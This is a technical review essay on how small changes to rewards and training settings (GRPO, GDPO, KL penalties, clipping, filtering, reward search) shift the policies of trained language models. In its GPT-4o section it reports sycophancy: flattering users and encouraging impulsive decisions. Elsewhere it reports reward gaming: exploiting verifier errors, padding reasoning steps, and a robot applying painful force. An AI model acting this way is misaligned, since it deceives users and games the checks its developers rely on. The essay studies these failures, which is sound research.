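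For random errors, the sign of J predicts the direction of learning, and its size helps predict the speed. For systematic errors, J at the start of training can badly mislead, because the policy changes how often the errors occur. The false-acceptance rate is more informative when researchers split it by the property that triggers the error. It is then useful to measure how often the starting model produces the trigger, how reliably the trigger earns a reward, and whether outputs that contain it are more or less accurate than average.

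A developer could estimate all three before training by checking a sample of the model's outputs with a trusted verifier. The sample has to be large. Egashira and colleagues used 9,216 responses to choose their phrases, and a sample of that size has about a 40% chance of missing a trigger that appears once in 10,000 responses. To find rarer triggers, the developer would have to repeat the check on the current policy's outputs during training. A verifier can also get worse at judging outputs as the model writing them gets stronger. In one case that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of wrong answers the verifier caught fell from 68% to 17%.

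Even a complete list of the reward's errors would not be enough to predict the outcome of training. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, two versions of OLMo-2 learned from the same responses with the same random rewards, so the reward errors were identical, but the outcomes still differed.

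## Policies trained on several rewards at once

Developers train most production models on several rewards at once, so they also have to decide how much each one counts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety, popularity with users, and agreement with the company's written rules for model behaviour.

The simplest way to combine rewards is a weighted sum. Developers also use gates, which give one reward only if the response has received another. They may also use different reward models for different prompts, such as a safety model for dangerous requests and a verifier for mathematics.

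### Where the best policy switches

Suppose a developer gives a model one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer within a length limit, and the model can follow one of three policies. The thorough policy is right 90% of the time and keeps to the limit 20% of the time. The balanced policy is right 80% of the time and keeps to the limit 60% of the time. The terse policy is right 60% of the time and keeps to the limit 90% of the time. If the length reward has weight w, a policy's average reward is its accuracy plus w times the share of its answers within the limit.

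| w | Thorough | Balanced | Terse | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.920 | 0.860 | 0.690 | Thorough |
| 0.24 | 0.948 | 0.944 | 0.816 | Thorough |
| 0.26 | 0.952 | 0.956 | 0.834 | Balanced |
| 0.60 | 1.020 | 1.160 | 1.140 | Balanced |
| 0.70 | 1.040 | 1.220 | 1.230 | Terse |

The best policy changes at w = 0.25 and again at w ≈ 0.67. Doubling w from 0.3 to 0.6 does not change it, but raising w from 0.24 to 0.26 lowers accuracy by 10 points and brings another 40% of answers within the limit. Two policies tie at each of these values, so this is the same jump as before, now caused by a change in a weight.

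Some compromise policies are not optimal at any weight. The balanced policy would be one of them if it were right 72% of the time and kept to the limit 55% of the time. The best of the three policies would then switch directly from thorough to terse at w ≈ 0.43, and accuracy would fall by 30 points.

Real models can follow many more than three policies, which may make the change gradual. Suppose accuracy is 0.9 − ks²/2 when a share s of the answers keeps to the limit. The best share is then w/k, up to a maximum of 1. With k = 1, raising w from 0.10 to 0.11 raises the best share from 10% to 11%. With k = 0.2, the same increase raises it from 50% to 55%. When k is zero, all the policies are equally accurate, so any positive w moves the best share to 100%.

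In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, and varied the weight on the length reward. Before training, 85.6% of the model's answers to AIME problems were over the limit. GRPO with a length weight of 1 cut this to 2.1%. Lowering the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the figure by less than half a percentage point, and it clearly rose only at 0.25.

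They attribute this to length being much easier to learn than correctness. Switching points could also explain it. If a model solves a problem 50% of the time with a long answer and 20% of the time with a short one, the short answer has a higher expected reward when w is above 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Weights of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 would therefore favour short answers, and 0.25 would favour long ones.

The same reasoning fits what happened when Liu and colleagues added a gate that let only correct answers earn the length reward. In the example, a short answer now earns 0.2 × (1 + w) on average and beats the long one only if w exceeds 1.5. With the gate and a weight of 1, 29.2% of AIME answers were over the limit after GRPO training, and accuracy was 53.3% instead of 50.2%. Lowering the weight now steadily increased the number of long answers, perhaps because the gate spreads the switching points of different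 problems over a wider range. These results are averages over many problems, so we can't tell from them whether the policy jumped on any single problem.

### How one reward comes to dominate

How much a reward can change the total depends on its scale as well as its weight. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained models to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The weights were equal, but correctness could change the total six times as much as format could.

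GRPO normalises only the total reward, so each reward's influence is proportional to its weight times its standard deviation within the group. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting music into programs, warns that high-variance rewards can dominate even when the developer gives the others substantial weights. If every response in a group has the right format, the format reward has no influence on that group.

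Liu and colleagues proposed Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which normalises each reward separately within the group, takes the weighted sum of the results, and rescales it across the batch. They argue that GRPO loses information about the rewards. For example, if one of two responses earns neither of two rewards, GRPO gives the other response the same advantage whether it earned one reward or both. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves more generally that GRPO can't distinguish combinations of rewards that add up to the same total.

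Normalising each reward separately doesn't always recover the difference. Liu and colleagues mention three responses that score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, and say that GDPO would learn from them while GRPO would not. But the two normalised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and GDPO learns nothing either.

In the tool-calling experiment, GDPO did somewhat better than GRPO. Averaged over five runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the correct format. He and colleagues found the opposite with confidence targets, where removing the division let the model learn. Division helps when a developer wants a small reward to have an effect, but it hurts when the size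 of the reward carries information.

With GDPO, it also matters whether the developer makes a bonus small through the reward's value or through its weight. A bonus of 0.001 for using the required tags could be a reward of 0.001 with a weight of 1, or a reward of 1 with a weight of 0.001. GRPO treats these identically, but GDPO does not. The table shows the difference for two groups of eight responses, before the rescaling across the batch. In the mixed group, half the answers are right, and the tags appear in half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. In the other group, every answer is right and half have the tags.

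| Group and response | GRPO | GDPO, reward 0.001 and weight 1 | GDPO, reward 1 and weight 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed: right, with tags | +1.001 | +2 | +1.001 |
| Mixed: right, without tags | +0.999 | 0 | +0.999 |
| Mixed: wrong, with tags | −0.999 | 0 | −0.999 |
| Mixed: wrong, without tags | −1.001 | −2 | −1.001 |
| All right: with tags | +1 | +1 | +0.001 |
| All right: without tags | −1 | −1 | −0.001 |

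In the middle column, a wrong answer with tags is as good as a right answer without them. In the last column, the bonus stays small even when every answer in a group is right, whereas GRPO magnifies it in that case. If nearly every group in the batch contained only right answers, the rescaling would enlarge the bonus again. So GDPO can make training either more or less sensitive to a small bonus than GRPO.

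Prompts can also compete with one another. He and colleagues penalize a wrong answer by p/(1 − p), where p is the confidence target. This penalty has no upper limit and would reach 99 at a target of 99%. Without GRPO's division, prompts with high targets can therefore dominate the updates to the shared parameters.

To control this, He and colleagues multiplied each prompt's rewards for right answers, wrong answers and declining to answer by (1 − p)^b. Because all three rewards are scaled equally, it is still best to answer when the chance of being right exceeds p and to decline otherwise. The optimal policy is therefore the same for every b, but the trained policies differed. With b = 0, the model soon learned to tell the targets apart, but the rate at which it declined to answer fluctuated sharply. With b = 1, it hardly distinguished the targets at all. He and colleagues got their main results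 by raising b gradually from 0 to 1.

The reward values may explain why b = 1 failed. With b = 1, a right answer earns 1 − p and a wrong answer earns −p, so the difference between them is 1 for every target. In any group where the model always answers, the advantages therefore do not depend on the target.

### Xu's effective reward

Xu extends his theory to models that learn several tasks, each with its own reward model. He assumes that the policy behaves as if it were maximising a single effective reward,

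R_eff(s, a) = w₁(s)·R₁(s, a) + … + w_N(s)·R_N(s, a),

where the weights add up to 1 and depend on the state s, which includes the prompt. For a request about explosives, the safety reward might have nearly all the weight.

If no reward model's scores change by more than ε, the effective reward can't change by more than ε. The earlier results therefore still apply, including the policy's jump at a tie and the continuity that an entropy bonus restores. Two responses can tie in the effective reward without tying under any individual reward model. For example, if the safety model scores a refusal 0.2 higher than an answer, the helpfulness model scores the answer 0.2 higher, and the weights are equal, the two responses tie, and a slight change in either model's scores determines which has the higher effective reward.

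Xu's main assumption is that the weights stay fixed when the rewards change. He says that without it, the effective reward could stop being continuous and the analysis would become much harder.

The assumption is harmless for the optimal policy. Suppose that 30% of the training copies of a prompt go to the safety model and 70% to the helpfulness model. The policy's input doesn't indicate which model will score the response, so the optimal policy maximises 0.3 times the safety score plus 0.7 times the helpfulness score. These weights come from the data, so changing a reward model doesn't alter them. Xu derives such weights only for tasks that draw on the same distribution of prompts, but the argument holds for any mixture of text prompts, because the prompt stays in the state throughout the response.

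The assumption is doubtful for the policy that training reaches. If correctness and safety scores vary independently within a group, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and GRPO normalises their sum, a gain of 0.5 in correctness adds 0.71 to the advantage. If the developer then doubles the safety scores, the same gain adds only 0.45, so changing the safety reward has reduced the weight of correctness.

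A reward can also affect prompts on which it has no weight. OpenAI's "Nerdy" reward favoured outputs mentioning goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, and such mentions also rose on prompts where the reward did not apply. In Xu's model the reward would have had no effect on those prompts because its weight there would be zero, but a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt.

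### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company started rolling it back three days later. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two explanations, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

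The second explanation, published on May 2, was more specific. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

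Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but together they could still have pushed the policy past a switching point. Suppose the primary reward favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 0.10, and two new signals each favour the flattering answer by 0.06. Adding either signal alone leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.04, but adding both puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.02.

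OpenAI has not published the reward weights or said what the primary signal was, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It also didn't describe retraining the model without the user ratings. So we can't tell whether the rewards changed a little or a lot, or how much the ratings contributed. If users rate flattery highly, the new reward was partly wrong from the start, and the model's response to it may have been proportionate.

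OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. No evaluation tracked sycophancy, and the general behavioural evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. These tests are an especially weak check because their measures include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained to earn those ratings will tend to do well on them whether or not its answers are better. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

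### Xu's experiment with three reward models

Xu ran his own test on a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model that takes images and text. The prompts fell into three classes (safety, human values and general), each with its own reward model. He trained Model-1 and Model-2 on the same data in the same proportions, but slightly modified the safety reward model for one of them. For Model-3, he used Model-1's reward models and removed about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal.

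Both changes caused large differences on safety and human-value benchmarks from outside the training distribution. Xu takes the first result as confirmation that a small change in the reward can shift the policy, and the second as evidence that small changes in the data can too.

Unlike the studies Xu cites, his experiment trains one starting model on two rewards that may be close. But he doesn't say how he modified the safety model or how far its scores moved. A modification that looks slight to a developer could reverse the ranking of many responses. He also reports no repeat runs with other random seeds, so chance could explain part of the difference. He says that two training frameworks gave comparable curves and final performance, which is some evidence against chance, but he gives no figures.

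Removing 200 prompts changes both the reward and which prompts share a batch, and therefore every later sample and update. To separate these effects, Xu would have needed to train more models with 200 randomly chosen prompts removed. A tie is plausible on the ambiguous prompts, where safety and helpfulness conflict, so removing them might well matter more than removing others, but the experiment doesn't show that it did.

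The algorithm, GRPO, may also have contributed to the result. Xu's runs normalised rewards within groups of eight responses, so a safety model that scored all eight almost equally could still have produced large advantages. If so, the result would reflect this normalisation more than ties in the optimal policy.

Xu is more cautious about the results of *MoDoMoDo* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which trained multimodal models on different mixtures of datasets. The best mixture beat a uniform one by an average of 5.24% on benchmarks from outside the training data. According to Xu, leaving out a single dataset caused large and uneven changes across the tests. He calls these results suggestive, because nobody knows how much a new mixture changes the effective reward, and leaving out a whole dataset is a large intervention.

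The results also provide some evidence against abrupt jumps. Liang and colleagues fitted a model that predicts scores from dataset proportions, and the mixtures they chose with it had the highest median accuracy and the lowest variance. Such a predictor would be much less useful if small changes in the mixture often changed the policy in unexpected ways.

### A test that could settle the question

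A decisive experiment would train copies of one model on rewards that differ by known amounts, with several runs for each reward. The rewards could differ only in a bonus for JSON output, which developers can set to an exact size, positive or negative. The sizes should cover several orders of magnitude, because a jump and a steep slope look the same at a single size. If the policy jumps at zero, runs with a small bonus and runs with an equally small penalty will produce policies that stay far apart however small the two become, whereas if it responds smoothly, the distance between those policies will shrink in proportion to the size of the bonus and penalty.

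The earlier sections give different predictions for such a series. The table assumes that JSON and prose answers are equally good and equally common at the start, and that choosing between them is a single action.

| Setting | JSON share with a bonus of 0.01 | With a bonus of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy, no penalty | 100% | 100% |
| Optimal policy, KL penalty with β = 0.1 | 52.5% | 50.2% |
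| Optimal policy, KL penalty with β = 0.001 | 99.995% | 73% |
| Plain policy gradient, 6.6 units of training time | 50.8% | 50.1% |
| GRPO without a penalty, all answers right, 2.7 units | 90% | 90% |

Running the series with and without GRPO's division, and with more than one β, would show which mechanism is at work.

Researchers would also need to measure the distance between the trained policies, not just their benchmark scores. One practical method is to train a classifier to tell which of two policies wrote a response. If it is right 75% of the time on new responses, half from each policy, the total variation distance is at least 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. Researchers can get an upper limit on this distance from the KL divergence between the policies, which they can estimate from the probabilities each policy gives to sampled responses.

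Policies trained on different rewards then have to differ more than runs on the same reward do. How much same-reward runs differ varies greatly between set-ups. In *MLToolBench* (2026), the success rates of three runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.0 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was about twice as large as the sampling error that papers usually report.

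*Why2Speak* (2026) compared a reward for accuracy with a reward for faithful reasoning, with three seeds each. A measure of how much the model's behaviour depended on its reasoning was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 under the accuracy reward, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 under the faithfulness reward. A researcher who ran only one seed of each could have concluded that either reward was better, depending on the seeds.

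The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose the standard deviation between seeds is 5 points, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. By the standard formula for comparing two averages, detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 16 runs per reward, and a difference of 2 points takes nearly 100. A jump from 50% to 90% JSON would be obvious from a handful of runs. Finding an abrupt change in behavior would therefore take fairly little compute, at least in a small model, while showing that a tiny bonus has only a tiny effect would take a lot.

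Ties complicate the comparison because they can also make runs on the same reward differ. If nothing in the reward favours either format, some runs may end up producing nearly all JSON and others nearly all prose. A small bonus might then change how many runs fall into each group without changing the outputs within either group, and averaging the runs would hide this. Researchers should report the result of every run. A wide split among runs with no bonus would also be evidence that the reward favours neither format.

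No published study appears to have done all of this, but several have done parts of it. Zhang trained one model five times on each of two test suites and found almost no difference in accuracy. Egashira and colleagues varied how often the word "python" earned a false reward. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) is probably the closest. It trained models to write code with three versions of a test suite: one with all the tests, one without those above a threshold of 10³, and one without those above 10⁵. It did three training runs per version at 7 billion parameters and three at 32 billion.

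At the larger size, changing the verifier barely affected accuracy, which was 61.7% (standard deviation 0.5) with the most heavily filtered test suite and 61.6% (0.2) with the full one. But it did change how the models failed. Programs from models trained on the filtered suite more often failed by exceeding resource limits, and this pattern held across seeds at both sizes. The study was not designed to measure reward sensitivity. Three versions of a test suite are too few to show whether policies change abruptly or gradually as the reward changes, and failure rates measure only part of the difference between policies.

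## How developers stabilise training today

Developers seldom have measurements of this kind, so they choose rewards and training settings mostly by trial and error. When a run goes wrong, they add a penalty, change a coefficient or return to an earlier checkpoint, and train again.

### What trial and error did to experts' rewards

This habit is older than the training of language models. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then watched 30 people with relevant experience, mostly PhD students, design a reward for a small grid world. The agent had to keep itself fed, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. A reward consisted of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

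Even so, 53% of the participants submitted a reward whose optimal policy failed the task when food and water were in opposite corners. Most participants had rated each state by how good it seemed, without considering how much reward an agent could collect by staying there. One of them gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and the optimal policy was to stay at the water and keep drinking.

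Participants also fitted their rewards to one algorithm. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test somewhat favours the discarded rewards, because each has to do better with only one of the three algorithms and the test ignores the settings the participant had tuned.

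The study's computer experiments are stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking (correlation 0.07), as did changing the learning rate (0.11). So, at least in this one grid world, whether a reward is good depends on the algorithm and its settings.

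### Changing the reward

The most direct fix is to add a penalty or bonus for whatever the reward left out. This can break a tie the way the developer wants, but developers usually choose its size and how it combines with other rewards by trial and error. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes a mathematics reward of 0.67 for a correct answer plus 0.33 for the required format. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics problems, multiplies the two rewards instead. If every answer in a group is wrong, the model still learns formatting from the sum, but it learns nothing from the product, which is zero for every answer.

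Adding a seemingly harmless reward can reduce accuracy. In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on the MATH dataset with a reward for correctness, then added a reward for putting the answer in a box. Averaged over three seeds, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.8% on MATH but rose from 82.9% to 83.9% on the easier GSM8K, so a developer who tested only on GSM8K would have missed the drop.

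Rewarding individual reasoning steps also lets a model increase its total reward by writing more steps. If each step scores 0.8, ten steps total 8 and twenty total 16. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that models trained on such rewards produced nonsense or unnecessary steps. Capping the step rewards and rewarding only the difference between neighbouring steps' scores reduced the problem. When the differences are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, so padding no longer raises the total.

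Developers also try to make the reward itself more reliable. Averaging several reward models removes some of their individual errors but not the ones they share, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with list-style answers and long summaries. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large open-weight model, describes a reward that combines rules, conventional reward models and language models that write evaluations. It says that conventional reward models give steadier scores than written evaluations but are easier to exploit. Developers still have to tune how much each source counts.

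Retraining the reward model on the current policy's responses deals with errors that were too rare to matter in the original data, but it also changes the reward mid-run. If many responses are nearly tied, the new reward model may score different ones highest, even when it is more accurate overall.

Developers try to supply the missing part of the reward before training begins, using curated preference data and written principles. Xu gives two examples that use written principles. In Constitutional AI, a model judges and revises answers according to a list of principles. In deliberative alignment, a model learns the text of a safety policy and reasons about it before answering. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a narrower version, in which each general prompt has its own rubric and a language model scores responses against it. *GLM-5* adds expert human answers as examples of style, because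 training on model-written answers alone tended to produce verbose, formulaic prose.

These methods can cover qualities that no program can check. But the rubric's wording becomes part of the reward, and developers can't predict how much editing a sentence will change the scores. The two technical reports describe complete training recipes, so their results don't show how much the rubrics or the human answers contributed.

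### The KL coefficient

RLHF recipes usually keep a KL penalty, but Dr. GRPO and DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), two variants of GRPO from 2025, drop it. A learned reward model is most reliable near the outputs it was trained on, so a penalty for moving away from them is useful. A mathematics verifier may stay accurate much further away, and a model learning to write long solutions has to move a long way. The case for dropping the penalty fails if the verifier has systematic errors that the policy can exploit.

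The coefficient varies widely even among recipes that use GRPO. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to review scientific papers, uses 0.1. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* uses 0.001, and *DeepTool* (2026) uses 0. By the formula for the optimum, going from 0.1 to 0.001 makes the log-odds of two responses a hundred times more sensitive to a difference in reward. (GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes the effective coefficient as well.)

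Experiments seem to conflict on whether the penalty prevents collapse. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO with a penalty coefficient of 0.04 learned from a reward given only at the end, but without the penalty its errors increased during training. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), a run with a coefficient of 0.001 still collapsed, and its reward fell to zero around step 900.

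The two penalties, however, kept the policy close to different models. The first used the version that had just written the training responses, which slowed each round of updates. The second used the model from which training started, with a coefficient one-fortieth as large. Both experiments held the reward fixed, so they concern training breakdown and don't measure sensitivity to the reward.

The penalty's effect also depends on how the software estimates it. GRPO usually estimates it for each sampled token as r − log r − 1, where r is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current policy. Differentiating this with respect to the token's log-probability gives 1 − r. The penalty therefore pushes a token back up with a weight of 999 if training has made it a thousand times rarer, but pushes it down with a weight of only 0.999 if training has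 made it a thousand times more common.

This asymmetry fits the argument in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) that the penalty mostly stops probabilities from falling far below the reference model's and does little to stop them rising. *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects the estimate by multiplying it by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the policy that generated the response. When the two policies are the same, the weight becomes −log r, or about 6.9 in either direction. The correction restores the penalty that the continuity results assume. Two recipes with the same coefficient can therefore restrain the policy quite differently.

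### Dividing by the standard deviation

Recipes also differ on whether to divide by the group's standard deviation. The table shows that all four combinations of these two choices are in use.

| Recipe | KL penalty | Division by the group's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Yes, but weak or absent in some domains, such as mathematics | No |
| *GLM-5*, reasoning stage | No | Yes |
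| *GLM-5*, agent stage | No | No |
| *Aryabhata 2* | No | No |
| *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* | Yes, 0.001 | Yes |

Developers drop the KL penalty for different reasons. *GLM-5* omits it to speed up improvement. *Aryabhata 2* omits it because the reference model and the policy wouldn't both fit in the memory of two graphics processors. This is a good engineering reason, but it is unrelated to how stable the policy should be.

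*Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares such choices by testing common techniques one at a time in the same software, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems of different difficulty. On easy problems, the models soon gave very similar answers, so the standard deviation of the rewards shrank and dividing by it produced excessively large updates. Training was more stable without the division. On hard problems, rewards stayed varied and the division made little difference.

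This result agrees with the earlier arithmetic of GRPO. It may also explain how *GLM-5* can keep the division in its reasoning stage, since its developers select problems that an earlier model rarely or never solved.

*Tricks or Traps?* recommends a compromise of subtracting the group's mean but dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If 90% of the answers in a batch are right, the batch's standard deviation is about 0.3. In a group where every answer is right and half have a bonus of 0.001, the bonus then gives advantages of about ±0.0017, compared with ±1 under GRPO. But if nearly all the answers in the batch are right, the bonus dominates again.

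### Clipped updates

Clipping restrains large steps in a single round of training, but it doesn't limit how far the policy moves over the whole run. At the usual limit of 20% per round, a token's probability can rise from 1% to over 50% in 22 rounds. At 28%, the limit that DAPO made popular, it can do so in 16 rounds.

DAPO raised the upper limit because clipping holds back rare tokens and can make the policy's outputs too uniform. *Tricks or Traps?* found that a higher limit helped post-trained models, but did little for base models and sometimes made them worse. The best limit tested was 32% for the smaller post-trained model and 28% for the larger one. *GLM-5* uses 28%.

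Yifan Zhang (2026) argues in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that clipping biases the update, and proposes replacing it with a KL term tied to the policy that wrote the responses. This matters most when a training system reuses old responses, as systems for long agent tasks often do. *DeepSeek-V3.2* instead excludes old responses that scored below their group's average and that the current policy has become much less likely to write.

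Some of the most effective stabilisers do not involve the reward. *GLM-5* describes a model whose attention selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier entries for each token. With a fast selection routine that could return different choices for the same input, performance dropped sharply after a few training steps. A slower routine that always returned the same choices fixed this. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports a similar mismatch in models that send each token through only a few of their subnetworks. The sampling and training software could choose different subnetworks for the same token, so the developers now record the choices made during sampling and reuse them in training. Without repeat runs, a developer could easily mistake a failure like this for a problem with the reward.

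### Filtering prompts and stopping early

DAPO discards every group in which all answers are right or all are wrong. GRPO magnifies a small format bonus most in these groups, so filtering by correctness also avoids that problem. A filter that keeps any group with varying total reward would keep them, because the bonus makes the total vary.

Filtering requires extra sampling. With groups of eight, a model that is right 95% of the time has to generate about three times as many responses to fill a batch. Choosing suitable problems beforehand reduces this extra sampling. For *GLM-5*, the developers kept problems that its predecessor seldom or never solved but that stronger models could solve. This selection also changes what the model learns, because it removes the ordinary problems on which a developer may want to preserve good behaviour.

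Another filter excludes responses that reach the length limit, since the model might have gone on to answer correctly. *Tricks or Traps?* reports clear benefits with a limit of 8,000 tokens but much smaller ones with 20,000, where many of the cut-off responses were only repeating text. At the higher limit, models trained with the filter also wrote longer responses. This makes sense because the filter removes the penalty for running out of space. Combining it with a length penalty therefore has opposing effects on the incentive to keep responses short.

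The same study compared weighting every token equally with weighting every response equally. When responses have equal weight, each token of a 100-token response counts ten times as much as each token of a 1,000-token response. Equal token weights worked better for base models, while equal response weights usually worked better for models that had already been post-trained. The study's preferred recipe, which combines equal token weights with the mixed normalisation described above, beat both GRPO and DAPO on average when training base models. The experiments covered only normalisation, clipping, filtering and token weighting, so they don't settle the dispute over the KL penalty.

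Early stopping is the simplest fix. It limits how far a small reward difference can move the policy, much as a KL penalty does, and it lets a developer keep a good model from a run that later fails. Some direct evidence supports choosing the best checkpoint instead of the last. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested 30 choices in designing rewards for simulated robots. Only four clearly helped, and one was keeping the checkpoint with the highest training reward.

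This rule would rescue the run that collapsed at step 900, but it would not help when the training reward keeps rising while the true quality falls. In that case, the developer needs a separate test to decide when to stop, and the test protects the policy only against the failures it detects.

### Training separate models and merging them

When several rewards conflict, some developers avoid training on all of them at once. The model card for DeepSeek's V4 series (released in April 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*) describes training separate experts with GRPO and then merging them into a single student model by on-policy distillation. The student writes responses and learns to match the probabilities that the experts give to each token.

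*GLM-5* ends with a similar step for another reason. Its reinforcement learning stages run one after another, and later stages erode earlier skills, so the final model learns from the checkpoints of the earlier stages. *DeepSeek-V3.2* instead combines reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in one stage to avoid such forgetting.

Distillation removes one source of jumps, ties between optimal policies, because only the teacher's own policy matches the teacher perfectly on a given prompt. But a teacher trained by GRPO may itself have jumped, and the student then copies the result.

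### Letting machines do the trials

Automated reward search still relies on trial and error, but a model carries it out. In the best-known method, Eureka, a language model writes several reward functions as code, the system trains a policy on each, and the language model revises the best one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one round in which eight rewards for teaching a robot arm to press a button produced success rates from 0% to 89%.

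Eureka revises rewards using numbers such as the success rate, which may not show how the policy succeeds. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated humanoid told to push a package gently to a target. Under Eureka's reward, it threw the package. The paper's system uses a model to analyse videos of the policy, describe what went wrong and rewrite the reward. The resulting policies followed instructions more closely than Eureka's and succeeded about as often. On the humanoid tasks, each search tested eight rewards in each of five rounds, which required training 40 policies.

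Cheng and colleagues went further by training the model that proposes the rewards. A small language model combines simple checks, such as whether the answer is correct or boxed, into a formula. The researchers train a policy with each formula, and the policy's score on validation problems becomes the reward for the model that proposed the formula. The resulting rewards raised MATH accuracy to between 60.5% and 60.9%, compared with 59.1% for correctness alone and 54.9% for a plain average of all the checks. The gain over correctness alone is small for the number of training runs. But on types of household tasks absent from training, the search raised the success rate from 29.7% to at least 65%.

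Search finds a reward that worked in the trials, but it gives no bound on what the policy will do if the reward, the model or the prompts change slightly. Cheng and colleagues guard against picking a lucky run by training new policies on the chosen reward and testing them on held-out problems. The score must also capture what the designer wants. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 9 of 67 policies for humanoid walking and crawling earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but both human raters judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a simulated patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

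These searches could also provide evidence about reward sensitivity, because they train many policies on rewards whose differences are known exactly. *A Bird's-Eye View* reports diminishing returns from later rounds, probably because the language model is mostly adjusting coefficients by then. This suggests small adjustments often leave the score much the same. Researchers would have to compare the policies to find out whether behaviour also stays the same.

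### Why practice took this form

Developers can't write down the true reward for a helpful answer, so they find many of the omissions in their reward only when they see how a trained model behaves. They also can't afford to repeat a full training run many times. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes thousands of reinforcement learning steps, and a careful comparison of two rewards might need 16 such runs for each.

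The constants in the theory are also unknown for real models. To use the action-gap result, a developer would have to measure the gap. If a model is right 80% of the time in prose and 78% in JSON on one prompt, as in the earlier example, reliably detecting the difference takes about 6,500 responses in each format by the standard formula. The developer would have to repeat the measurement for other prompts and as training changed the model, so it is usually easier to try a bonus and look at the result.

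Heuristics also have the advantage that developers can test them directly on the model they intend to use. The boxed-answer experiment showed, without any theory of ties, that the bonus lowered MATH accuracy. Reliable engineering has often come before its theory. Steam engines, for example, pumped water out of mines for about a century before Carnot explained what limits their efficiency. Controlled tests also help developers discard bad heuristics. Of the 30 choices in *A Bird's-Eye View*, 26 showed no clear benefit, including several that its own researchers had proposed.

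Xu's description of current fixes as reactive is therefore only partly fair. It fits a penalty that a developer adds after finding a new kind of cheating, but it fits KL penalties, clipping and prompt filters less well, since they restrain a run before anyone knows what will go wrong. His complaint that these methods come without a guarantee is harder to answer, because a successful test covers only the behaviours it measured, in one model with one set of settings. Booth and colleagues' grid world and *Tricks or Traps?* both give examples of choices that worked well until the settings or the model changed.

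## Which guarantees exist and what they leave out

Researchers had been proving results about rewards and policies for decades before Xu's paper, and Xu builds on several of them. He calls his bound on optimal values standard, and his entropy result uses a property that Geist and colleagues published in 2019. His claim that developers rely on trial and error because of "the absence of a formal theory of stability" is therefore wrong if taken literally. It is closer to the truth if it means that developers had no theorem they could use before changing a language model's reward.

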